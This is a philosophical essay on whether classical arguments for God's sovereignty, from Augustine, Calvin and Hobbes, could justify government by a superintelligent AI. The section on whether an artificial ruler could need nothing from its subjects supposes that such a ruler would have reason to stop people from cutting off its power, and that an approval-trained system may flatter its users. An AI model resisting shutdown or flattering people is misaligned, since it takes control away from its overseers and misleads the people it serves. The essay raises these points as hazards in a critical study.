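# Divine sovereignty as a precedent for rule by a superior artificial intelligence

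## What was claimed for God's rule, and why it bears on artificial rulers

Divine sovereignty is God's supreme right to rule his creatures, as distinct from his power to do so. Christian theologians and philosophers from Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, to John Locke, writing in seventeenth-century England, held that human beings rightly live under God's rule and that this subjection does not degrade them. Many of them thought that subjection to another human being might well be degrading. Their reasons bear on whether an artificial system far more capable than human beings could rightly govern them, and on how living under its government would affect their standing.

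Early Christians described themselves as God's slaves, and this was more than a figure of speech. Bonar (2025) points out in *Why were ancient Christians enslaved to God?* that in the ancient Mediterranean, gods such as Apollo, Zeus and Cybele legally owned slaves and put them to work. Paul told the enslaved Christians of Corinth that they belonged to the *kurios*, a Greek word usually translated as "Lord" that also meant a slave-owner, and he told the free that they belonged to Christ. He wrote that both were "bought for a price", so none of them owned themselves any longer.

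Yet Paul treated the word "slave" as an honour, introducing himself as a slave of Christ at the start of his letters to the Romans and the Philippians. *Obey as to the Lord*, a study of his advice to slaves at Ephesus, takes "slave" there as a title of leadership. *Freedom and Slavery* likewise calls it a title of honour, and notes that the patriarchs and prophets of the Old Testament bore the similar title "slave of God". Augustine counted every human being as God's slave but, according to a 2025 review of Toni Alimi's *Slaves of God*, denied that any human being is by nature the slave of another. Locke thought that no adult is naturally subject to another's commands, but that all adults are subject to the God who made them. These writers accepted from God a subjection they would have called a misfortune or a wrong if another person had imposed it, and some of them boasted of it.

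The boast may have owed a good deal to its surroundings. *How Many Slaves Does God Have?* (2025) finds no clear basis in scripture for the idea that everyone is God's slave, and connects the idea's rise with a Roman world that saw the emperor as master and head of the household. If so, the comparison came easily to people who lived among masters, which is a reason not to treat their pride as evidence that they were right. But they also gave arguments, and a reader who shares neither their world nor their faith can still judge them.

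The arguments served two different claims, that God has a right to rule and that living under his rule does not degrade anybody. Neither claim implies the other, so an argument that establishes one may do nothing to support the other. A prison may degrade its inmates even if the governor has every right to give them orders. On a mountain walk, someone may follow a friend's lead all day with no loss of dignity, although the friend has no right to command anything.

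### Three ways in which rule may degrade

The complaint takes at least three forms: that rule dominates people, that it displaces their own judgment, and that it marks them as inferior.

Domination is the oldest of these in political thought. Roman writers used *dominatio* for the relation between a master and a slave, and modern republicans (named for the Roman tradition, not a party) have built a theory of freedom on the idea. Pettit (2026) gives the current version in *Domination and Subordination*. A person is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Having the power is enough for domination, even if it is never used. For example, an employee is dominated if she can speak out at election time only because her boss,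 who could sack her for it, good-naturedly lets her say what she likes.

Elsewhere Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, pictures a person before a row of open doors, with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his own discretion. On this view the doorkeeper's kindness changes nothing, because the person has no protection if his mood turns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the robustness requirement and suggests that it may be republicanism's central insight. It explains why republicans object to gentle slave-owners as well as brutal ones. But they do not object to every power that one person has over another. Pettit reserves the serious complaint for power over the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society, such as speaking, associating and moving house. People have enough protection,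 he suggests, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Whether a perfectly benevolent God or machine would fail this standard is a hard question that needs separate discussion.

Rule may also displace a person's own judgment. The political philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), held that to obey is to do what someone tells you because he tells you to. If a clerk thinks an instruction unjust but follows it because his superior gave it, he has replaced his own judgment with his superior's. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave a more exact account, in which an authoritative command gives the subject a reason to act and also a reason to set aside some of the other reasons for and against acting. The more reasons a command excludes, the more judgment the subject gives up. A manager's order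 may exclude the employee's view that another method would be quicker, but not the objection that the work is dangerous or immoral. A ruler whose commands covered every part of life and excluded every objection would displace far more of the subject's judgment.

The complaint about inferiority is different again, and the political philosopher Niko Kolodny made it the subject of a long book, *The Pecking Order*, in 2023. As Wilson (2024) explains in his review, Kolodny imagines an ideal state that meets all its subjects' claims to a better life and violates none of their rights, and he finds that it would still have to justify placing some people above others. He calls this subordination. The people above may have more power, more authority or more "regard", by which he means the courtesy, respect and readiness to serve that a person can expect from others. Townspeople who step off the pavement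 for the members of one family, and never get a nod in return, stand beneath that family even if it has never harmed them or ordered them about.

Subordination differs from domination in more than its range. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, subordination exists only where the parties register the difference between them. The stronger must use the power or welcome having it, or the weaker must submit by showing fear of it or gratitude that it goes unused. A person can be dominated without noticing, and may learn only years later that someone had such power over her. Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, also restricts his complaint to inferiority to "another natural individual", which on its face excludes both God and machines.

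A relationship may deserve one of these complaints but not the others. The clerk may be free to resign tomorrow, and the employee with the indulgent boss may never receive an order she thinks wrong. A defence of God's rule that rests on his goodness might reassure someone who fears bad commands but not someone who objects to being subject to anyone else's will.

### Authority, power and advice

Defenders of God's right to rule had to show that God has practical authority, which is the standing to oblige someone to do something simply by commanding it. *How does God relate to mature rational agents?* (Swan, 2026) puts practical authority at the centre of the present debate about that right. Power and expertise are similar enough to practical authority to be confused with it.

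Suppose three people tell you to hand over your car keys. The first is your doctor, who says you shouldn't drive because you have had a seizure. The second is a robber with a knife. The third is a judge, who has ordered you to surrender the car to your creditor because you lost a lawsuit.

You have a strong reason to comply in all three cases, but the reasons differ in kind. The doctor's words are evidence. If she is right, it was already dangerous for you to drive before she spoke, and if she has misread the scan, the reason she seemed to give you never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this theoretical authority: a doctor's diagnosis gives you a reason to believe something, and you decide what to do about it. The robber does change your situation, but only by threatening to harm you if you refuse. An earlier edition of the encyclopedia says that mere power operates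 "completely in the realm of threats and offers", and you have no obligation to the robber once he has gone.

The judge creates a duty that did not exist before she spoke. You can be bound by her ruling even if you think it is mistaken. If she had named your van instead of your car, you would have owed the van, so the duty comes from the fact that she gave the order, not from anything special about cars. Philosophers call such reasons content-independent. Her authority also has limits, and if she told you over dinner to hand your keys to a stranger, you would have no duty to do it.

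Thomas Hobbes drew much the same distinction in *Leviathan* (1651), between command and counsel. Someone who commands expects no reason for compliance other than his own will, while someone who counsels argues from the hearer's benefit. Hobbes takes his examples from the Bible. "Kill not" is a command, because we are to obey it because God wills it. "Sell all thou hast; give it to the poor" is counsel, because the speaker adds that the hearer will have treasure in heaven. Hobbes also thought that whoever commands aims at his own benefit. That fits a king better than a God who has nothing to gain, but the distinction does not depend on it.

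Many of God's impressive attributes would therefore not amount to authority. Defying him would be imprudent if he is omnipotent, as with the robber, and ignoring him would be foolish if he is omniscient, as with the doctor. Mark Murphy's *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002) set the terms of the modern discussion, and Swan accepts Murphy's point that God's perfections give everyone excellent reasons to comply with his directives, but that such reasons are not a duty to obey. Some believers will find this conclusion shocking, but to reject it they have to explain what gives a very powerful and well-informed adviser the authority of a judge.

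### The precedent and the transfer test

An artificial ruler here means a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than human beings, that makes binding political decisions itself and is not merely a tool of human officials. The closest example in the literature on domination is the warehouse software described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its algorithms assign work and cut the hours of workers who fall short, or fire them, and the workers typically have no way to contest the result. But a firm installs that software for its own purposes and can presumably remove it, so the workers still have a human master indirectly, whereas no human would control an artificial ruler.

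One likely objection to an artificial ruler is that it is shameful for people to take orders from a superior they did not choose. Religious belief offers a counterexample, since believers have felt no shame in obeying God, whom they regard as a legitimate, non-human ruler whom nobody elected and nobody can dismiss. If God's wisdom and goodness removed the shame, then enough wisdom and goodness in a machine ought to remove it too. The comparison has occurred to philosophers of religion. *A Quick Thought on Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Philosophy of Religion* (2016), a short post on a philosopher's blog, raises, but does not answer, the questions of whether future superintelligent beings could create obligations for us and whether they would have obligations to us in return.

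The appeal to precedent can fail in two ways. The arguments for God's right to rule may never have worked. Or they may have worked because of a premise that is true of God but could not be true of anything engineers build, in which case a believer can consistently accept God's rule and reject a machine's. Finding out which does not require belief in God, because each argument can be read as a claim that if a being of this description existed, it would have a right to rule. The method, called here the transfer test, is to set out the premises one by one and ask which of them an artificial ruler could satisfy, both in principle and on present evidence. The distinction matters because a machine might in principle be a wiser legislator than any parliament, even if nobody had good grounds for thinking that a particular machine was.

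A simple argument from gratitude shows how the test works:

1. God has given human beings great benefits.
2. Whoever receives great benefits owes the giver gratitude.
3. The proper form of this gratitude is obedience.
4. So human beings owe God obedience.

The first premise applies only in part to an artificial ruler, which could in principle cure diseases and keep the peace but could not have given the human race its existence. On present evidence the premise is false of such a ruler, since none exists to have benefited anyone. The second premise raises a doubt that does not arise for God. People owe thanks for what someone gives them out of goodwill, which is why they hardly owe thanks to a river for irrigating their fields. It is unsettled whether a machine could bear goodwill towards anyone, as opposed to producing good results.

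The third premise fails for God and machine alike. If a surgeon saves your life and waives her fee, you owe her thanks, perhaps for good, but she does not gain the right to tell you whom to marry. Murphy, Swan and Nicholas Hadsell agree that gratitude cannot ground divine authority, though Swan rejects Hadsell's own case for that authority. The argument would therefore fail to support an artificial ruler even if the machine had no shortcomings. Gratitude also does little to support the claim that God's rule does not degrade its subjects. Thankfulness for a gift is harmless enough, but on Kolodny's account, thankfulness that a superior has refrained from using his power is one way people submit as inferiors.

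Theologians and philosophers relied chiefly on arguments that are harder to dismiss. Augustine started from the premise that God needs nothing from those who serve him. Calvin and Hobbes appealed to God's supreme will and irresistible power, and Locke to a maker's right over what he has made. Others have based God's right to rule on his superior wisdom and goodness, on his being a parent to the human race, or on a covenant, a public agreement in which a people accepts his rule and he binds himself to terms. There is also an argument from equality, that because God rules everyone, no human being is the master of another.

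## Augustine on serving a master who needs nothing

Roman slave-owners kept slaves to benefit from their work. Anyone who calls human beings God's slaves therefore has to explain what God gains from them. Augustine answers that God gains nothing in *City of God*, the defence of Christianity he began after the Goths sacked Rome in 410. God does not need the cattle that people once offered on his altars, or even human righteousness, and only the worshipper benefits from worship. Augustine writes that nobody would claim to benefit a fountain by drinking from it, or the light by seeing.

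Theologians call God's complete independence aseity. In Book XIII of the *Confessions*, Augustine writes that God would not tire without human helpers or have less power without their service, and that he is not like a field that lies waste unless somebody tills it. In *The Literal Meaning of Genesis*, his commentary on the creation story, Augustine holds that we need God's lordship but God does not need our service.

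### The argument in steps

Together with what Augustine wrote about Adam's sin, these passages yield an argument that God does not exploit those who serve him:

1. A rational creature's good lies in God, and it cannot be happy apart from him.
2. God lacks nothing, so he gains nothing when his creatures serve him and loses nothing when they refuse.
3. A creature stays united with its good by obeying God, and cuts itself off by preferring its own will to his.
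4. So obedience benefits the creature that obeys and brings God no profit.
5. A master exploits his servants only if he profits from their service at their expense.
6. So God does not exploit those who serve him.

The first four steps are Augustine's own. He claims pagan support for the first, opening the tenth book of *City of God* with the Platonists' view that God alone can make angels or human beings happy. A few chapters later, he adds that a true sacrifice is any work we do for the sake of union with God, the supreme good. The last two steps put his point into modern language. Augustine does not define exploitation, but his fountain comparison is a good reply to anyone who suspects that God benefits from being served.

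Augustine argues in effect that God can require something without needing it. A piano teacher may require scales every morning, but she loses nothing if her pupils never play them. The God of the Bible asks first for oxen and rams, then for praise and a contrite heart. Augustine reads the animal sacrifices as symbols of what God really wanted, which was for people to love him and their neighbours.

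The third step is the strangest, because it concerns a command that looks pointless, God's order to Adam and Eve not to eat the fruit of one tree. Augustine insists that the fruit was harmless, since God would have planted nothing evil in Paradise, and that eating it was wrong only because God had forbidden it. Adam stood to gain from obedience itself, which Augustine calls "in a sort, the mother and guardian of all the virtues", whereas a patient whose doctor forbids shellfish gains by avoiding a food that would make him ill. The benefit to Adam follows from step 1. If union with God makes a creature happy, and submission preserves that union, then obeying may do the creature good even when the order has nothing else to recommend it.

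A critic could reply that if obeying God is beneficial only because he punishes the disobedient, then obeying an armed robber or a brutal slave owner is beneficial in the same way. Augustine's partial answer is that disobedience was its own punishment, because people who had refused to obey God found that their own minds and bodies would no longer obey them. That harm follows from the act much as a hangover follows from drinking, and nobody inflicts it for gain. But in the same chapter he writes of a power that "deters with so terrible a penalty", and of eternal death, which makes the comparison with the robber harder to reject.

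Step 5 also needs repair. A prison governor who works his prisoners to exhaustion for a children's charity keeps nothing for himself but still exploits them. The argument requires that nobody profit at the servants' expense. Augustine held that God foresaw how evil human beings would become, and also what good he would draw from their evil. This leaves open whether some creatures suffer for a good that others enjoy. Augustine would reply that God is only making good use of an evil he did not cause, but a reader must already trust God's justice to accept this, so God's lack of need is not a sufficient defence by itself.

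Even a successful version of the argument would answer only the complaint about exploitation, not those about domination, the displacement of judgment and inferiority. A master who takes nothing from his servants may still be able to interfere with them whenever he likes. The six steps also don't establish that God has a right to command. A doctor can tell you that following her advice is good for you without having a right to your obedience. When Augustine explains why Adam owed God obedience, his first reason is that God created Adam, which is a different argument.

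### Human masters

Although Augustine thinks serving God is good for the servant, he holds that human mastery had no place in the world as God made it. He reads Genesis as giving human beings dominion over fish, birds and beasts, but not over each other, because God did not want a rational creature made in his image to rule any but irrational ones. He observes that the righteous men of the earliest times were shepherds rather than kings, and adds that the word "slave" does not appear in scripture until Noah uses it to brand a son who had sinned. He derives the Latin word for slave, *servus*, from *servare*, to preserve, because victors in war sometimes preserved captives whom they were entitled to kill.

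Human masters also have needs. Augustine contrasts God, who does not need our service, with us, who need our bodies' service and suffer when they fail. A Roman landowner similarly depends on his field workers, and his orders will tend to follow his needs whether or not they suit the workers.

Augustine did not conclude that Christians should free their slaves. He thought slavery came into the world as a just punishment for sin, and he repeated the apostle Paul's advice that slaves should serve their masters heartily and with good will. He wrote that those who could not obtain their freedom could make their slavery "in some sort free" by serving out of love instead of fear, until God brings all human power to an end. He even thought the low position did the slave as much good as the high one did the master harm.

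This is the weakest part of his case. Augustine admits that wicked men often own devout ones, so he cannot mean that each slave is a worse sinner than his master. He has to say that all human beings are guilty and that God distributes the penalties justly, by a method nobody can inspect. He similarly says that every victory in war, even one by the wicked, humbles the losers by God's judgment, either to correct their sins or to punish them. One could defend any enslavement this way, including one's own.

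Augustine did set a standard for masters. In a just man's household, he says, those who give orders really serve the people they seem to command, and they rule from duty and mercy, not from love of power. This approximates God's rule in that the ruler aims at the good of the ruled. But the householder still benefits from his cook's work, so he is judging his own case when he decides that the arrangement is good for the cook.

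### How service could be freedom

Augustine defines a free will as one that is not "the slave of vices and sins". A gambler who resolves every Monday to stop, and is back at the tables by Thursday, has no legal master but still cannot do what he himself wants. Augustine thought everyone had been in something like this condition since the fall. In Paradise, Adam could do everything he wished because he wished only for what he could do. He lost that power by trying to be self-sufficient, and instead of independence he got a "hard and miserable bondage" to the devil, to whom he had yielded by sinning.

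Augustine thinks authority passes down a chain in which God rules the mind, and the mind rules the body and its appetites. Obedience to God is therefore supposed to restore the mind's control over those appetites. He holds that a mind that refuses to obey God has no proper authority over anything beneath it, even if it seems to keep its vices in order. He also considers it happier to be the slave of a man than of a lust, and counts the lust for ruling among the cruellest, so the owner of a hundred slaves may be more thoroughly enslaved than any of them.

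Augustine also argues that the pursuit of knowledge can itself become a trap, because human minds make mistakes. He says we therefore need a master whom we can obey without misgiving and who helps us in a way that preserves our freedom. He is describing God, and any other master would find these conditions hard to meet.

There are two doubts about this account of freedom. First, if freedom is only a match between what people want and what they can do, a prisoner could become free by learning to want nothing outside his cell. Augustine can avoid this result by also requiring the will to be aimed at its true good, but this depends on step 1 again. If our good does not lie in God, obeying God is no cure for the gambler's condition, or at best one discipline among others. Second, Augustine may have replaced freedom from a master with freedom from one's own desires. A slave who masters his temper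 and stops drinking has gained something valuable, but his owner can still sell him. The phrase "in some sort free" suggests that Augustine could see the difference.

### Did he mean it literally?

Toni Alimi, a philosopher at Cornell, argues that slavery was close to the centre of Augustine's thought and far more than a figure of speech. In *Toni Alimi's "Slaves of God"*, a short account of his own book, Alimi (2024) traces part of the idea to Lactantius, an earlier Christian writer from North Africa. Lactantius held that religion is slavery to whatever one worships, whether the true God or false gods. Augustine used this theory to criticise Rome, arguing that ordinary Romans, who boasted of their liberty, were slaves of abusive gods, while their leaders impiously treated the gods as their own slaves.

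The *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s review of *Slaves of God* reports Alimi's view that Augustine also took from Cicero the idea that slavery could be useful even to the enslaved, and from Seneca the idea that it was not generally immoral. The philosopher James K. A. Smith (2025), in *Is slavery integral to Augustine's theology?*, describes redemption in Augustine as a better owner buying the slave from a worse one, rather than as release. In a sermon on Psalm 123, Augustine compared the faithful to a slave under the whip who watches his master's hand, longing for the signal that he has had enough. In John's gospel, Jesus tells his disciples that he no longer calls them slaves but friends, and Augustine commented that a good slave can also be a friend.

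Alimi calls this "benevolent domination", because God is the only master who is never cruel, yet nobody can hold him to account. Alimi revisited the charge in a 2025 article on divine domination.

Alimi also claims that slavery to God was a crucial premise in Augustine's defence of human slavery. In his review of *Slaves of God* for Mere Orthodoxy (2025), the theologian Myles Werntz reports the argument that everyone begins as God's slave, and that most are runaways who need bringing back. A human master can help by directing his own slaves towards God, so on this view owning people is neither good nor bad in itself, and a master may use it well or badly. According to Werntz, Alimi likens this reasoning to Augustine's defence of force against the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa. In this account, Augustine thought that an eternal gain justified a temporary loss of freedom, and that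 Christian masters could free their slaves in the deeper sense by forcibly converting them.

The idea that religion is slavery to God, which Augustine took from Lactantius, cannot by itself have led him to defend chattel slavery if Smith is right that Lactantius denounced it. The Bryn Mawr reviewer suspects that Alimi overstates the contrast between the two men, so the example is open to dispute. The French philosopher Simone Weil, whom Werntz discusses in Mere Orthodoxy, also took slavery to God seriously, and drew from it a duty to work for the liberation of labourers. Augustine added the belief that people may be forced towards their good, and he was confident that masters and bishops were fit to force them.

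Reviewers have largely accepted Alimi's account. Smith reviewed it alongside Matthew Elia's *The Problem of the Christian Master*, which argues that modern admirers of Augustine have inherited the slave-owner's point of view, and he thought the churches needed to reckon with both books. The Bryn Mawr reviewer found Alimi convincing on Augustine's debts to earlier Latin authors but wished he had made more of inscriptions, papyri and the prospect of being freed, which would have given a fuller picture of daily life under slavery. Smith writes that Augustine owned no slaves, but the Bryn Mawr reviewer writes that he once did. Werntz writes that Cicero opposed slavery, which is hard to reconcile with the use Alimi thinks Augustine made of him.

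A rival reading, which also has good evidence, is that Augustine cared chiefly about love and the fulfilment of the creature, and that "slave" was one image among several. He takes every rule about sacrifice to be about the love of God and neighbour. He holds that the purpose of true sacrifice is fellowship with God, whereas Roman owners did not usually want fellowship with their field slaves. On Alimi's own account, God's faithful slaves inherit God himself, which makes them heirs as well as property. The reviewer of *Slaves of God* notes that Alimi also recognises how loosely Augustine sometimes described the relation.

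The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Love and fulfilment explain why Augustine thought serving God was good for the servant, while slavery describes their relationship: God owns his creatures, may coerce them, and answers to no one. The sermon on the whip and the comment on slave and friend make it hard to treat slavery here as a figure of speech that Augustine would have given up if challenged. Yet his whole defence of God's ownership depends on God taking nothing from his creatures, unlike every Roman owner. Augustine's argument would therefore rule out a being who owned people and lived on their work, however kindly he treated them.

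### Could an artificial ruler need nothing from us?

Computers need electricity, chips, cooling and space. People now supply all of these, so existing systems are far from aseity. A future system with its own factories and repair machines might need nothing from people, but it would still need land, water and energy, which people need too. Augustine quotes a psalm in which God says that he would not tell us if he were hungry, because the world is his. A machine could be in that position only if it controlled the resources its subjects live on.

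Augustine remarks that Adam's disobedience brought trouble on human beings but not on God. An artificial ruler would be more vulnerable, because it would have to keep running in order to rule. If its subjects could cut off its power, they could prevent it from achieving its goals, so it would have a reason to stop them even if it didn't value its own survival. Some of its commands might then protect its position at its subjects' expense, as emergency laws sometimes do for human governments.

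Assigned goals are a subtler kind of need, because anything with a goal lacks something until it reaches that goal. The God of classical theism lacks nothing. How much this difference matters depends on the goal. If developers train a system to win its users' approval, it needs that approval and may flatter people to get it. If a company builds one to raise profits, the shareholders gain from the users' obedience, and the company is like the governor with the children's charity, though its cause is less deserving. But if the goal is the subjects' own welfare, the system would gain from their obedience only as a nurse gains from her patient's recovery, which is not exploitation.

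The argument therefore does not require aseity. A judge needs her salary, but she can still hear a case without exploiting the litigants. The repaired step 5 requires only that the ruler ensure nobody profits from the subjects' service at their expense. An artificial ruler could meet that condition in principle, but it would be difficult to show that a particular one did. A record of good conduct would be limited evidence, because a machine that depends on people has reason to treat them well whatever its aims, just as an owner feeds a slave whose labour he wants. The record would become informative only after the dependence had ended, when it might be too late to act on it.

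A ruler's need for its subjects also protects them. Medieval kings who wanted taxes had to summon parliaments and make concessions. A ruler that needed nothing from its subjects would have no motive to exploit them, but it would have no stake in their survival either. Augustine can rely on God's goodness to ensure that they are cared for. Someone who borrows only his premise about need has an argument that applies to an indifferent ruler as well as a kind one.

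### Could it be its subjects' good?

Step 1 is much harder to satisfy. An artificial ruler might supply clean water, cures for diseases and reliable advice, and Augustine would have agreed that these are goods. But he held that God *is* the good that makes a rational creature happy, and that no amount of these other goods could take its place.

Augustine held that angels surpass humans in power but, like everything else God created, need God both to exist and to flourish. He asks which angels people should trust about the way to eternal life, those who demand sacrifice for themselves or those who direct it to God. He thought the Platonists were wrong to give divine honours to angels, whether good or bad. An artificial ruler would belong with the angels on this scheme, since it too would be a made thing with needs of its own. It would also fit his description of idols, because Augustine believed,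 on Alimi's account as summarised in a review of *Slaves of God*, that followers of false religions ultimately serve human inventions. For Augustine, then, God's rule would not be a precedent for rule by an artificial intelligence, even in principle.

Readers who do not share his theology may be less certain. Most people find part of their happiness in others, and some might conceivably find part of it in the company of a machine. That would still not give them a reason to obey it, since friends make each other happy without either taking orders. Augustine can connect fulfilment with submission because he thinks the creature owes its whole being to God and comes to ruin by turning away from him. Enjoying a machine's conversation does not imply that kind of dependence.

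Without step 1, a weaker argument remains. The ruler's commands are good for people and it takes no unfair profit from them, so obedience is in their interest. This argument is reasonable, but it supports obedience only where the particular command has good effects, so it gives no one a reason to obey the order about the tree. It also raises the question of whether people could get the same benefits in other ways, such as by taking the machine's advice and leaving the decisions to a parliament.

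Augustine's account of freedom does not apply to a machine either. He could say that someone who prefers her own will to God's loses everything and gains nothing worth having. But a woman who would rather run her own life, mistakes included, than follow a machine's instructions is not obviously choosing her destruction. If the machine overrules her, she loses something, even if she ends up healthier and richer. Anyone who defends the machine has to show that it knows enough, and is good enough, to make that loss worthwhile, and then that this would entitle it to overrule her.

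## Calvin and Hobbes on sovereign will and irresistible power

Augustine argued that obeying God is good for us, but that does not explain why God has a right to command us. John Calvin, the French theologian who led the Protestant church in Geneva, and Thomas Hobbes both defended that right without appealing to our benefit. Calvin held that human beings belong to God, whose will is the highest standard of justice. Hobbes held that God has a right to rule us because we cannot resist him. Both denied that God answers to anyone, but Calvin detested the idea of a God who is merely powerful, whereas Hobbes thought power was enough to justify God's rule.

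### Belonging to God

In Book 3 of his *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, Calvin begins his account of the Christian life by claiming that we belong to God and not to ourselves. He concludes that our reason and will should not govern what we do, that we should not aim at what pleases us, and that we should forget ourselves as far as we can. He reasons that God has set believers apart for his service, and that putting a sacred thing to ordinary use insults God. This differs from Locke's claim that a maker has a right over what he has made, though Calvin also borrows Paul's image of a potter who may do as he likes with his clay.

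The complaint that rule displaces people's own judgment seems to fit Calvin exactly. He writes that the surest way for people to destroy themselves is to obey themselves. He says that the philosophers put reason alone in charge of conduct, whereas Christians must make it give way to the Holy Spirit. Calvin's believer gives up his own judgment permanently and in everything, unlike a clerk, who defers to his superior only during working hours.

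Calvin thinks the believer loses nothing worth keeping by surrendering to God. He observes that the poor man yields to the rich man and the servant to the master, yet each privately believes himself superior and "sets up a kind of kingdom in his breast". Someone who gives up this kingdom has no room left for pride or greed. He comes to regard his talents as deposits from God for his neighbours' benefit, and since nobody can enrich God, he gives to other people what he owes to God. This is a believable account of how devotion might improve someone, though people also lose some of their vanity by raising children or nursing the sick, and it does not show that God has a right to the surrender.

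### A will with nothing above it

Calvin says more about God's right later in the same book, where he defends predestination, the doctrine that God decided before creation whom he would save and whom he would condemn. Opponents objected that to condemn people who had not yet done anything was more like a tyrant's caprice than a judge's sentence. Calvin replies roughly as follows:

1. God's will is the cause of everything that exists, and nothing comes before it.
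2. So there is no higher standard to measure it by, and it is itself the highest standard of righteousness.
3. So whatever God wills is righteous because he wills it.
4. God owes nobody an account of his reasons, and human minds are unfit to judge them.
5. So nobody can justly complain of what he does.

Calvin also has a seemingly easier answer, that all human beings are sinners and God condemns only those who deserve it, but this answer depends on the five steps too. When his opponents ask who made human beings sinners, Calvin accepts that God ordained Adam's fall as well, and rejects the milder view that God only permitted it. He admits that the decree is dreadful, and says that we must always come back to God's pleasure, whose cause is hidden in God himself.

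Step 2 does not follow from step 1. If the universe began with an uncaused burst of energy, that burst would be the first cause without being a standard of right and wrong. Calvin would reply that God's will is perfect as well as first. He calls absolute power a heathen fiction and says that God is not lawless but "a law to himself". He cites Plato for the view that people need laws because of their disordered desires, which God does not have. Calvin also answers the objection that Paul's potter shows only that nobody can stop God. He asks how the judge of the world could do wrong, and says that God by nature loves justice and hates injustice.

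This reply is hard to combine with step 3. If God's willing something makes it righteous, then calling him a lover of justice means only that he loves what he wills. Similarly, a metal bar near Paris defined the metre until 1960, so it was one metre long by definition and nobody could sensibly praise its accuracy. If God instead wills things because his nature is just, then "just" has a meaning independent of his will, and we may ask whether it is just to condemn people not yet born. Calvin is certain that it is, but under step 4 nobody can check.

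God's subjects therefore cannot judge him, because his will is the standard of judgment and he does not explain himself. They also have difficulty recognising an impostor. Ordinarily, if a stranger said that God wanted you to kill your neighbour, the wickedness of the order would be good evidence that it did not come from God. A person who believes that anything God wills is righteous has to rely on other evidence, such as scripture, and then on whoever interprets it.

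Reformed theologians, who work in Calvin's tradition, have begun to discuss divine sovereignty in the language of modern republicanism. According to *Reformed Theology and the Politics of Divine Authority* (2025), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's annual meeting, Reformed accounts of political freedom usually draw on beliefs about how God governs, but the tradition's leading figures disagree about God's freedom and rule, and so about human freedom and just politics. The paper treats the threat of divine domination, and the domineering politics that people can infer from it, as a neglected cause of the disagreement. A prince who believes that supreme power owes nobody an explanation, for instance, may decide that he need not explain himself either. The paper also identifies a strand of Reformed thought chiefly concerned with eliminating domination. Both sides can draw on the *Institutes*,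 where Calvin rejects absolute power in the same paragraph in which he denies that God is accountable.

### Sons and servants

Calvin's best answer to the charge of degradation concerns how believers obey. In the *Institutes*' chapter on Christian liberty, he compares people under the full rigour of God's law to slaves with a daily quota, who dare not enter their master's presence until they have finished it. Children bring their parents incomplete and partly botched work, confident that their willingness will make it acceptable. Calvin wants believers to serve God as these children serve their parents, and he quotes a prophet's promise that God will spare them as a man spares a son who serves him.

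Reformation21's *Blog 138*, a short commentary on the passage, points out that the father still requires works from his son but accepts them lovingly even when they are imperfect. The son's place in the household no longer depends on the quality of his work. A child with a bad drawing can still look his father in the eye, as Pettit's test requires, but a slave with an unfinished quota cannot do the same with his master. Calvin adds that fear would spoil the service anyway, because God accepts only what people do to honour him, and they can hardly honour him while wondering whether their efforts offend him.

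In the same chapter, Calvin also softens the demand that God's will preside over every action. He holds that many outward things are indifferent, so believers may use them or leave them alone. He describes a man who starts to doubt whether he may use linen for his sheets and napkins, then doubts hemp and even the coarsest fibre, and finally thinks it a crime to step over a twig in his path. Calvin holds that God does not want this. Believers should direct their whole lives to God's glory, but God leaves choices such as which napkins to use up to them.

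These are real concessions to the dignity of the subject, but they apply only to those God has chosen to adopt. He excludes the others from the inheritance that, in Calvin's words, he "predestines to his children", so they face a judge rather than a father and may not question the sentence. Even the children depend on their father's goodwill. Calvin believed that God never revokes an adoption, which is firmer protection than a master's good mood, but no child could enforce it. Sons also grow up and stop taking orders, a difficulty that modern arguments from parenthood have to address.

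### Hobbes's derivation

Hobbes had a political reason to look for a basis for God's right to rule that involved no church. Jones recounts in *The Natural Kingdom of God in Hobbes's Political Thought* that Hobbes told Charles II in 1662 that he had written *Leviathan* because preachers used Christ's kingdom as a pretext for rebellion. Hobbes distinguished God's prophetic kingdom, which existed in ancient Israel and would return with Christ, from a natural kingdom, in which God rules through reason over everyone who acknowledges him. No covenant established the natural kingdom, so God's right to rule it must have another source.

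Hobbes, in *De Cive*, a treatise of 1642, and again in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, the thirty-first chapter of *Leviathan*, finds that source in power. His argument has these steps:

1. By nature, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
2. People keep a natural right until they have a reason to lay it down.
3. Human beings are roughly equal in strength, so if all of them kept this right they would destroy one another in war. Fear therefore gives them a reason to lay it down and set up a sovereign by agreement.
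4. A being whom all the others together could not resist would have nothing to fear from them, and so no reason to lay its right down.
5. So such a being would keep its right to rule.
6. God is such a being.
7. So God has a right to rule human beings, and he has it because of his power, not because he created them or has been good to them.

According to Hobbes, everyone had the right to rule at the start, and power explains only why God still has it, not where it came from. Families who share a village well agree to take turns because they would otherwise fight, but God is like a farmer with his own well, who needs no such agreement and goes on drawing water whenever he pleases.

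Hobbes says that God usually punishes people because they have sinned, but he accepts the severe conclusion that God could justly have afflicted them with disease and death even if they had not, as he does animals, which cannot sin. Hobbes cites the Book of Job, where God answers an innocent man's complaint by pointing to his own power. He also holds that atheists are God's enemies, not his subjects, because a king in the proper sense governs by words, promises and threats, and atheists do not recognise any of God's words as his.

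Hobbes traces the duty to obey God to human weakness. He distinguishes two kinds of natural obligation. In the first, physical obstacles take away liberty, as when the heavens and the earth "obey" the laws of their creation. In the second, hope or fear takes it away, because the weaker party despairs of resisting the stronger and has to yield. Hobbes holds that we owe God obedience of the second kind.

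In a dispute with the Anglican bishop John Bramhall, Hobbes cited Paul's verses about the potter and the clay and concluded that God's power alone justifies anything he does. Calvin had expected someone to read the verses this way, but his own reading went beyond the potter's power to God's nature as a just judge.

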